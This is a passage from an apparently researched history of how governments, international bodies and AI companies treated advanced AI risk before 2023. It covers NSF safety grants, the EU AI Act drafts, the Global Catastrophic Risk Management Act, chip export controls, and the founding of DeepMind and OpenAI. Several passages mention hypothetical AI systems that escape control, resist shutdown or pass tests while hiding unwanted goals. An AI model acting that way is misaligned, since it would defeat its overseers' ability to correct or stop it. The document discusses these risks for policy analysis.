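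The commission could answer that China would pursue AI anyway, and that a country that fell behind would have little say over the rules. It also did not recommend a complete break with China. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that American and Chinese researchers shared projects, talent and supply chains, unlike the two sides in the space race, and that severing the ties that benefited basic research would be counterproductive. In the same draft, it ended the introduction with "America must lead the charge" and supported export controls.

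The answer is reasonable if the worst outcome is that a rival gets AI first, but not if the winner might lose control of the system, which was Katja Grace's objection to talk of an arms race. The commission's main recommendations depend on American developers keeping control of what they build. The State Council made the same assumption about Chinese developers.

### International principles and American drafts

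While defence officials planned for competition, other parts of government were writing principles for the ethical use of AI. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI, and its 36 members and six other countries signed up to them. The principles cover shared prosperity, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Under the safety principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.

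Any unsafe system would fail this standard, whether it was a faulty lift controller or a superintelligent system that resisted shutdown. The OECD did not discuss AGI in the principles. When it revised them in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. A government could have asked for this in 2019, since it did not depend on later technology.

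The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. They agreed that AI systems should not, as a rule, make life and death decisions, and opposed using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also observed that AI might in the long term challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency. This concern is about how people understand themselves, which AI could affect without threatening anyone's survival. States formally agreed to both texts, but neither is binding. Both are commitments on AI in general and barely mention advanced AI risk.

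The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public about safety and control in 2016, published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It listed five protections:

- safe and effective systems
- freedom from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation when an automated system is in use
- access to a human alternative

The first would have developers test a system before using it and accept that the results might be a reason not to use it. That is a useful habit for any dangerous system, but the office was concerned with software that screens job applicants or patients, and the document created no legal duty.

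Congress had meanwhile told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published drafts in March and August 2022 on how companies should identify, measure and manage the risks of their own systems. In June, Anthony Barrett and colleagues argued in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that the framework should address catastrophic risks explicitly, and proposed additions. The final version, published in January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. A worried alignment researcher might ask for something similar, though NIST did not connect this advice with AGI.

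### What three reviews of guidelines counted

Companies, professional bodies and campaigners also published ethical principles, and by 2019 there were enough for researchers to compare them systematically. These comparisons include *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019), *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Thilo Hagendorff, 2020).

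| Review | Documents | Coding method | Closest result on advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Coded the texts by hand and grouped the codes into 11 principles | 60 documents call for avoiding harm |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Coded the texts by hand for 47 principles in eight themes | About a third call for considering long-term effects |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Compared which issues each guideline covered | Lists malevolent AGI among subjects that guidelines rarely or never discuss |

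None of the three gives the number of documents that mention AGI, so a percentage can't be calculated from them. Using the closest figure, from Fjeld and colleagues, would be misleading because a company can consider the long-term effects of its products on jobs or the environment without considering whether machines might escape control.

The guidelines gave other subjects more attention. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 documents and privacy in all but one. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84. All three reviews drew their categories from the guidelines themselves, so AGI would probably have had its own category if it had been a common subject. But a short passage, such as the footnote in which the EU's expert group recorded its disagreement about AGI, could easily be lost among hundreds of coded sentences.

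The reviews also provide less evidence about governments than their size suggests. Only 18 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied came from government agencies, and 19 came from companies. Some of the strongest statements on superintelligence came from outside government. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute coordinated in 2017, called for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves.

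### Chinese and United Nations texts that raised the subject

The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 explicitly encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published them with leading universities and an industry alliance. The academy was a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, but it didn't speak for the Chinese state.

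Three weeks later, an expert committee that the science ministry had set up to advise on AI governance published its own principles. The committee called for research on the potential risks of future, more advanced AI, without using the term AGI. In September 2021 it added ethical norms, under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. These texts are closer to official policy than the Beijing principles, and their wording about advanced systems is vaguer, much as the European Parliament's was after members edited Delvaux's draft.

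The most detailed Chinese treatment of the risk was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its seven authors included Huang Tiejun of the Beijing academy and Gao Wen, a computer scientist who led a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen. They identified three sources of danger: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that people can't control.

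They proposed judging an AGI by its abilities, motivations and behaviour. They said that during research, developers should build interpretable models and strictly constrain the system's basic values. When deploying a system, developers should choose its motivations and give it human values. Much of this is what others call alignment, and it covers the system's goals as well as its reliability. They were less clear about what consciousness added to the danger. They did not give a method for instilling human values, which no one had in 2021.

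The paper states its authors' views, not the government's. But one author, Gao, had lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a study session on AI in October 2018. Xi Jinping asked officials at that session to prevent the technology's risks and keep it safe, reliable and controllable. By 2021, China's leaders therefore had access to someone who took AGI risk seriously, though this doesn't show that he raised it with them or that they agreed.

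UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. He proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among states and others on digital technology, that might promote regulation of AI "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". Elsewhere in the report, he called for more work to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", and for a regular UN report on global risks. Both passages use terms familiar to alignment researchers, but Guterres did not argue that AI itself was an existential risk, and the compact also covered internet access and data protection. Member states had asked for his recommendations, but he made them as head of the UN's staff, and no state was bound to agree.

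### Whether the long term distracts from the present

Some researchers who studied bias and surveillance thought even this much attention to advanced AI was a mistake. In June 2016, Kate Crawford, who co-chaired one of that year's White House workshops, wrote in The New York Times that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested they feared it because they were less exposed to the harms AI was already causing.

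In October, Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) argued in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. One of their examples was software that judges used to assess whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists had found it almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. The software was already affecting defendants, and courts could act on the problem that year.

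Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that wealthy backers were funding companies to build AGI in the name of making it safe, and that those companies were producing the systems that exploited workers and spread harmful content. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors paid for much alignment research. Her complaint is stronger than the claim that long-term concerns distract from present harms, because it blames those concerns for some of the harm. Some alignment researchers shared her objection to building AGI.

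Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) replied to the distraction argument in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI*. They thought it was wrong to divide the field into two camps, because the problems are connected. Research that makes today's systems easier to interpret may help people understand more powerful ones, and institutions that learn to regulate current products will be better prepared for later ones. The White House had used a similar argument in 2016 to justify concentrating on the present. The argument supports cooperation between the camps, but a ministry with one vacancy would still have to choose between an expert on discrimination and an expert on AGI.

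Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the two labels mixed up four separate questions:

- how capable the AI systems are
- how soon, and for how long, their effects are felt
- how certain researchers are about those effects
- how extreme the effects might be

The answers don't always go together. Software that wrongly denies someone a loan uses existing technology and does well-understood harm to one person at a time. A surveillance state could also use existing technology, but it might last for generations. AGI is a future technology whose effects are uncertain and possibly extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme can be used to identify what a disagreement is about. For instance, Crawford and Calo mostly cared about certainty, while Bostrom cared about how extreme the outcome could be. The scheme doesn't settle how much certainty a government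 should give up to guard against a worse outcome.

All four authors worked at Oxford or Cambridge institutes that studied the long-term effects of AI, so they had an interest in defending the subject. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen started instead from existing AI. They observed that research on present harms rarely considered existential risk, and argued that existing AI could increase the danger from other sources, for example by worsening relations between nuclear powers or spreading false information during a pandemic. They offered this as a hypothesis about plausible causes and did not estimate how much AI adds to the danger. The hypothesis makes present harms relevant to human survival, but a government that acted on it could reduce disinformation and still do nothing about loss of control over AI.

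The claim that concern about advanced AI distracted from present harms has little support as a description of what governments did before 2023. Official texts covered fairness and privacy extensively, while AGI appeared in a few footnotes, recitals and brief passages. This doesn't mean that present harms crowded out advanced AI risk, because officials who thought AGI was science fiction would have ignored it anyway. Crawford and Calo were also writing about researchers and public debate, where superintelligence was more prominent.

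Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from its immediate harms, in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Government departments differ from the public in this respect, because a department with a fixed budget can spend more on one risk only by spending less on something else.

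## Public money and law before 2023

Spending and legislation are usually clearer evidence of attention than a mention in a strategy document. Before 2023, the US government asked for alignment research without setting aside money for it, and Congress passed two laws that touched on advanced AI risk. Meanwhile, the European Union was drafting a law that came to cover general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses.

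### A research priority without a budget

The White House report of October 2016 came with a companion on federally funded research, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. NITRD is the programme that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. Its task force wrote a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which begins with the possibility that AI systems will one day rewrite much of their own software. To keep such systems safe, the task force wanted research on four things:

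- systems that check whether their behaviour still matches their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to infer its users' values, goals or intentions
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This is much closer to what MIRI and Bostrom had asked for than any of the main report's recommendations. The task force also listed badly specified goals among AI's safety problems, and cited a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk alongside the cleaning-robot paper. But it also wanted research towards AGI, and its passage on that research does not mention the dangers.

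The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015. The task force did not assign any part of such spending to value alignment. It also declined to set research agendas for individual agencies, which would choose work that suited their own missions and budgets. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* likewise describes investment "in areas consistent with the unique missions of each agency". No agency's mission was to control AGI, so every agency could follow the plan without working on that problem.

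When officials updated the plan in 2019, they reprinted the paragraph word for word and added that methods for containing AI must keep pace with its capability. Alongside this they listed safety and security work that agencies had begun since 2016, including guidance on automated vehicles and three military and intelligence research programmes on attacks against AI systems. One of these, TrojAI, looks for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. Researchers might use similar techniques to look for unwanted goals that a model had acquired in training, but the programme was about human saboteurs. The list was probably incomplete, but it included no programme on value alignment, which would have been an obvious entry.

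The White House was revising the plan again in early 2022 when it heard from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank. GCRI (2022) agreed with officials that designing human values into AI systems was an important open research area. Officials had been calling for this research for more than five years.

### AGI in an American statute

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The Act became law on 1 January 2021.

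The Act's first purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research. The Act also created a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists thirteen subjects on which the committee must advise the President. The third is the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence".

Congress turned part of the 2016 advice on monitoring into a legal duty. But the duty is to follow progress, and the Act does not describe AGI as a danger. A committee could comply whether it feared AGI or wanted America to build it first. American competitiveness comes first in the Act's list of subjects, so Congress may have cared at least as much about building AGI before other countries as about safety.

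Elsewhere, the Act treats safety as one issue among several. It required the government's next strategic plan for AI to support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". Congress also noted that AI research might carry risks apparent "as early as the basic research stage". It told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to report on options for requiring grant applicants to submit an ethics or risk statement. Such a rule could have made researchers address risk in every publicly funded AI project. It would not have applied to the private laboratories that were building the largest models with their own money.

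The Act includes no programme or budget for AGI safety. Congress authorised specific sums for other purposes, such as $10 million for an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

The advisory committee's first report was due within a year, but the Commerce Department did not name the members until April 2022. They included Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had urged governments to monitor AI for themselves. The committee published no formal findings until its first report in 2023, two years after its duty to advise on progress towards AGI began.

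### The National Science Foundation's safety grants

Public grants for alignment before 2023 are hard to identify, partly because agencies rarely used the word. A grant for teaching robots to infer what people want might help with alignment even if the applicant was interested only in robotics. Large grants with related labels can also be mistaken for alignment funding. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an award to seven universities to make machine learning more secure. That work is useful but differs from alignment, since even a perfectly secure system can pursue the wrong goal.

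The best candidate for a public alignment programme is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which offered $20 million to American universities and research organisations. It was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), is dated 27 February 2023.

NSF's $20 million programme of safety research grants was announced two months too late to count as public spending before 2023, and about three months after the release of ChatGPT. The announcement on LessWrong, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, describes "a year of negotiation". If that is right, NSF was not simply reacting to public excitement about ChatGPT, because its officials were taking the idea seriously in early 2022, when few people outside the field were discussing it. The claim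 comes from someone who supported the programme, and a negotiation can fail, so it is evidence of interest within NSF but not of a decision to spend.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme, under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, and the LessWrong announcement called this support "essential". If the grant was part of the advertised $20 million, it covered a quarter of the total and taxpayers were to provide the rest. Even the first large public programme in the area therefore depended on a donor already worried about the risk.

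In its call for proposals, NSF asked for protection against systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the alignment problem, but did not mention AGI or extinction. NSF also invited research on inspecting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that external tests would miss. This research is relevant to Yudkowsky's worry about systems that pass every test while they are weak.

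NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. According to the LessWrong announcement, this meant that NSF would not fund research likely to speed up AI in general. A reader pointed out that the exclusion is narrower, because a project that revealed how models work could still qualify even if developers used its results mainly to build more powerful ones.

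According to NSF, the first grants totalled $10.9 million and went to eleven projects. Alignment researchers had helped to bring the programme about, but most of the money went to research on the reliability of robots, vehicles, power networks and other autonomous systems. Researchers at Harvard planned to study the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term", and another team hoped to align AI systems with human values while preventing bias. Some of the other research may also help with advanced AI, but counting the programme's full $20 million as alignment funding would overstate how much governments spent on alignment, even in 2023.

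### Regulating AI by its intended use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Unlike the ethics guidelines of 2019, it would bind companies, with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. The Commission wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It proposed to ban a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to regulate most other AI systems according to what they were for. The main test had three steps:

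1. The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, states the system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.
2. That purpose is compared with a list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and policing. Safety parts in products such as medical devices also count as high-risk.
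3. If there is a match, the provider must manage risks, check its training data, document the design, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. If there isn't, the provider has few duties or none.

This approach works well for software that ranks job applicants. Its maker knows what it is for, can test it on that task and has to disclose that purpose to sell it. The approach also appeals to legislators because they can leave harmless uses of the same technology unregulated.

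The developer of a language model like GPT-3 can honestly describe it as a tool for producing text, which is not on the list. The developer therefore has almost no duties under the Act, although customers might use the model to rank job applicants, mark essays or advise patients. The Act applies fully only when another company builds a hiring product on the model and states that purpose. That company is then responsible for the training data and design of a model that it did not make, usually cannot inspect and may reach only over the internet. A fault in the model may appear in hundreds of products, and each seller has to discover it separately.

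The Commission could add new uses to the list, but only within areas the law already named. The list would still not have covered a far more capable model released with no stated purpose.

### From exemption to a delayed duty

Member state governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, which they take turns chairing for six months each. Three of these presidencies changed how the draft treated general-purpose AI.

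| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules; duties depend on intended use |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Outside the law until somebody gives it a regulated use, and that person is then responsible |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Developers must meet several of the high-risk requirements if their systems might have high-risk uses |
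| December 2022 | Council's agreed position, completed under the Czech presidency | Similar duties, but only once the Commission has decided how they should apply |

The Slovenian draft was the first to give general-purpose AI a separate article, which mostly protected developers. It confirmed that selling such a system did not by itself make anyone subject to the law. A reader who only searched the drafts for the term could mistake this exemption for a new control.

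French officials reversed the approach, and the Czech presidency then softened it. In the version that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, the Commission would first consult, study the costs and technical difficulties, and set out the details in a further legal act. A developer could also avoid these duties by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the system for anything high-risk. This exemption applied only if the developer made the statement in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

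Ministers adopted this position six days after the release of ChatGPT, but diplomats had already settled the text in November, so the change came from arguments about earlier models.

### Who wanted general-purpose models covered

The Future of Life Institute, which had coordinated the Asilomar principles, was among the first to press for the change. It argued that AI systems were becoming more general, so a law written for single-purpose systems would soon be out of date. It also pointed out that an exemption would make small European companies legally responsible for models built by much larger foreign ones. The second argument was probably more persuasive in Brussels, and someone could accept it without believing in advanced AI risk.

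On the other side, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. OpenAI took a similar view in a paper it gave to EU officials in September 2022, which *Time* magazine made public the following June. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. The American government also lobbied against the new duties, which it considered very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

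The companies had an interest in this result, but their argument had some merit. The high-risk requirements were written for finished products. A provider of hiring software can test whether the software treats men and women equally, but the developer of a language model cannot test every use a customer may find for it. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also objected to the duties in August 2022, fearing that they would discourage people from publishing models openly and so give large companies more control over AI.

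These objections support dividing the duties between the two companies, but not exempting the developer, because only the developer can examine the training data or retrain the model. The Council's plan to adapt the requirements later was a reasonable answer to the practical problem, but it postponed the hardest decisions.

The dispute was mainly about who should be responsible for present harms when one company builds a model and another sells the product, rather than about advanced AI risk. Alignment researchers worried about a system escaping human control, which would not be part of any system's intended use. This could also happen in a laboratory before the system went on sale, and the Council's text exempted systems developed and used only for scientific research. A developer could therefore have followed every rule in the draft and still trained a dangerous model for its own experiments.

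The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a recital lists problems of control related to "alignment with human intent" among the risks. The Council's December 2022 text had no comparable passage. That text was only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament had not yet voted on its own, so no developer had any duty under the AI Act before 2023.

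### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The American law that came closest to addressing advanced AI risk was not mainly about AI. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that the standalone bill died in the Senate. The Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October shows that its supporters had also proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. A version became law as part of that bill on 23 December.

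The senators' original bill would have set up a committee from across the government. The final law, as it stands in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate "an assessment of global catastrophic risk". They had a year to deliver the first report and must produce a new one every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next thirty years, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. Officials must then plan how to keep people alive and meet their basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise.

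The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. It does not name AI, but its last example, intentional or accidental threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies", is clearly broad enough to include advanced AI. The wording covers both misuse and accidents during development, which were one of alignment researchers' fears.

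The officials who carried out the Act interpreted it this way. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, prepared the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. AI was one of its six subjects.

*Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2023) describes the law as a significant step and reports that no nation had previously undertaken a detailed analysis of these risks. The law required the United States to carry out such an analysis, but it had not yet done so when the article was written. The law binds only the government, requiring officials to consider catastrophic risks and prepare for the aftermath of a catastrophe, and places no obligations on companies that might cause one.

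In October 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates subjects for Congress, study the catastrophic risks of AI, including AGI. A 2019 article from that office had described AI with broad reasoning abilities as highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The foundation thought newer forecasts had made this view outdated, and that there might be only a decade or two to prepare.

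Maggie Hassan, one of the four senators behind the bill, later described Congress's attention to the subject at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). She said that many of AI's public safety risks had received considerable attention, but that there had been "less focus on so-called catastrophic risks". Her example was terrorists using AI to develop weapons, so loss of control may have received even less attention.

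### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. This rule had the largest effect on powerful AI of any American rule from this period. A chip needed a licence if it met or exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that many AI developers used, met or exceeded both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version with slower connections that stayed below the second limit.

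The official purpose was national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department wrote that China used advanced computing to build modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and better military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The department also discussed advanced AI as one of the capabilities that worried it.

The controls are binding, concern AI, and limit access to the computing power needed to train the largest models. An alignment researcher might welcome some of their effects. The Foundation for American Innovation listed them among the White House's recent efforts on AI, in an article that also discussed the difficulty of controlling AI systems. One could easily count them as the strongest government response to advanced AI risk before 2023.

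The Commerce Department's export controls don't count as attention to advanced AI risk under the definition used here. The department was worried about the Chinese military's use of AI, while alignment researchers were worried that AI built anywhere might do something nobody wants. The controls also left American companies, which were building the most capable systems, free to train models of any size.

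Jeff Alstott of RAND described possible rules aimed at the second danger when he testified at Hassan's hearing. He wanted owners of large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them to the government, secure them against theft and check who was using them. He also wanted oversight of the training and release of powerful models. His proposals would apply inside the United States, based on what the computers could train, regardless of who owned them.

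Some officials may also have wanted the chip rules because of the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Jason Matheny, who had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, held a senior technology post at the White House until the summer of 2022, and Alstott had worked there too. Both knew the arguments about advanced AI, and governments do not always publish all their reasons for a policy. But their careers do not establish that these arguments influenced the rules. If internal papers from 2022 gave loss of control as a reason for the rules, the classification would have to change.

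The effect of the controls on the risk is also uncertain. They might have slowed some developers and given everyone more time, or they might have led China to build its own chip industry faster and made the two governments less willing to cooperate on safety.

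## What AI developers said and how they set up their companies

Before 2023, no law specified what an AI developer had to do if it came close to building AGI, so developers could only set rules for themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had an unusual reason to do so, because some of their founders thought the technology they were working on might one day kill everyone.

### DeepMind's early warnings

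Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, told Persuasion that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on safety. Legg had completed a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and received a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute.

Legg gave his views to Alexander Kruel, who started asking researchers about AI risk in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

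Legg also gave a reason to start building. Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how an AGI would work, so he thought that trying to make one provably safe in advance would produce very shaky analysis. A reader objected that researchers could understand a design without building it, and could check which designs were safe before trying any. Legg was more prescient about publicity. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that by the time mainstream researchers took it seriously, large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

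### The ethics board and the talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Three years later, a newspaper ran an article headlined *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* DeepMind had declined to reveal who sat on the board.

In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* published the fullest public account of how the board was meant to work. A source told the magazine that the founders and Google had signed an agreement before the sale giving the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the board's power rested on a contract, which made it potentially stronger than anything OpenAI or Anthropic later adopted. But outsiders could not find out who decided whether a system was an AGI, how the board voted, or whether Google could replace its members.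 DeepMind had not built an AGI by the end of 2022, so the agreement's main provision had not been tested.

The oversight board met at least once, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Hassabis wanted the best AI researchers to work in a single careful team, sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project, and he had invited possible competitors to hear about it. *Book review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, includes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard. Both men backed OpenAI, which launched in December 2015. An oversight board needs well-informed members from outside the company, and such people in this field were likely to have their own plans for AGI.

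DeepMind's founders also tried to become more independent of Google. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

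According to The Verge, this was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told the outlet that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" and still had operational autonomy. The spokesperson's statement does not contradict the Journal's account, which came from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* identifies five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides (including whether its decisions are binding) and its resources. Google's council was least useful in the case the founders had worried about, because the Google executives on it could stop DeepMind from acting recklessly but were unlikely to stop Google.

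### Why OpenAI's founders started a competitor

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

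This email and many others became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI published some of them to defend itself, and lawyers produced more as evidence for a trial in 2026. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogued that evidence as the trial went on. The founders wrote the emails in private, years before the dispute, so they are better evidence of motives than what anyone has said since. But each side had reasons to choose the ones that helped its case.

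Altman's plans at first included several safeguards. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation should own the technology. If it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide. Researchers would have "significant financial upside", but it would not depend on what they built, which he hoped would reduce conflicts of interest. He promised to support regulation aggressively and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

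In November he went further, suggesting that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted employment contracts to mention the rule. The rule was precise, but it would have covered only release and not training, and alignment researchers feared that a dangerous system could escape before anybody released it. Musk replied that OpenAI should be more independent of Y Combinator, and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Neither discussed the safety rule further in that exchange.

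OpenAI's founders publicly presented it as a laboratory that would share its research widely. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that this might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed in part. He accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the results. He also noted that sharing helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

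### The break with Musk

OpenAI's original structure came under financial strain within two years. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

In 2017 Sutskever told Musk that experiments on large computer clusters were driving progress. He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion, and that in as little as four years an overnight experiment with the right algorithm would have a real chance of producing AGI. OpenAI had 600 of the specialised chips it needed and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

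On 21 July Musk forwarded a news story about China's new AI plan, which the State Council had released the day before, and suggested it was another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and set out three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "government project", with two question marks for the date. Brockman therefore seems to have expected a government to take over eventually, though hardly any government then had a plan for doing so.

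The negotiations over the for-profit company broke down because of disagreement about control. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they were worried about what this would mean if the company succeeded. They said that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", which Musk had worried Hassabis might create, and that they did not want a structure in which Musk could create one. They also told Altman that they had been unable to trust his judgement fully during the talks because they didn't understand what he wanted.

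Musk left the board in February 2018. By the time he sued OpenAI, he had a commercial interest because he had started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, and its account was as much a legal defence as a history. But the founders' 2017 letter largely supports OpenAI's account on the question of control.

### The Charter's promise to help a competitor

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

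The promise assumed that two careful developers competing in the final stage of development are more dangerous than one developer with everyone's help. Brockman had expressed the same attitude in a message to Musk in January, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same message, he predicted that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Alignment researchers did not consider the problem solved three years later, or at the end of 2022.

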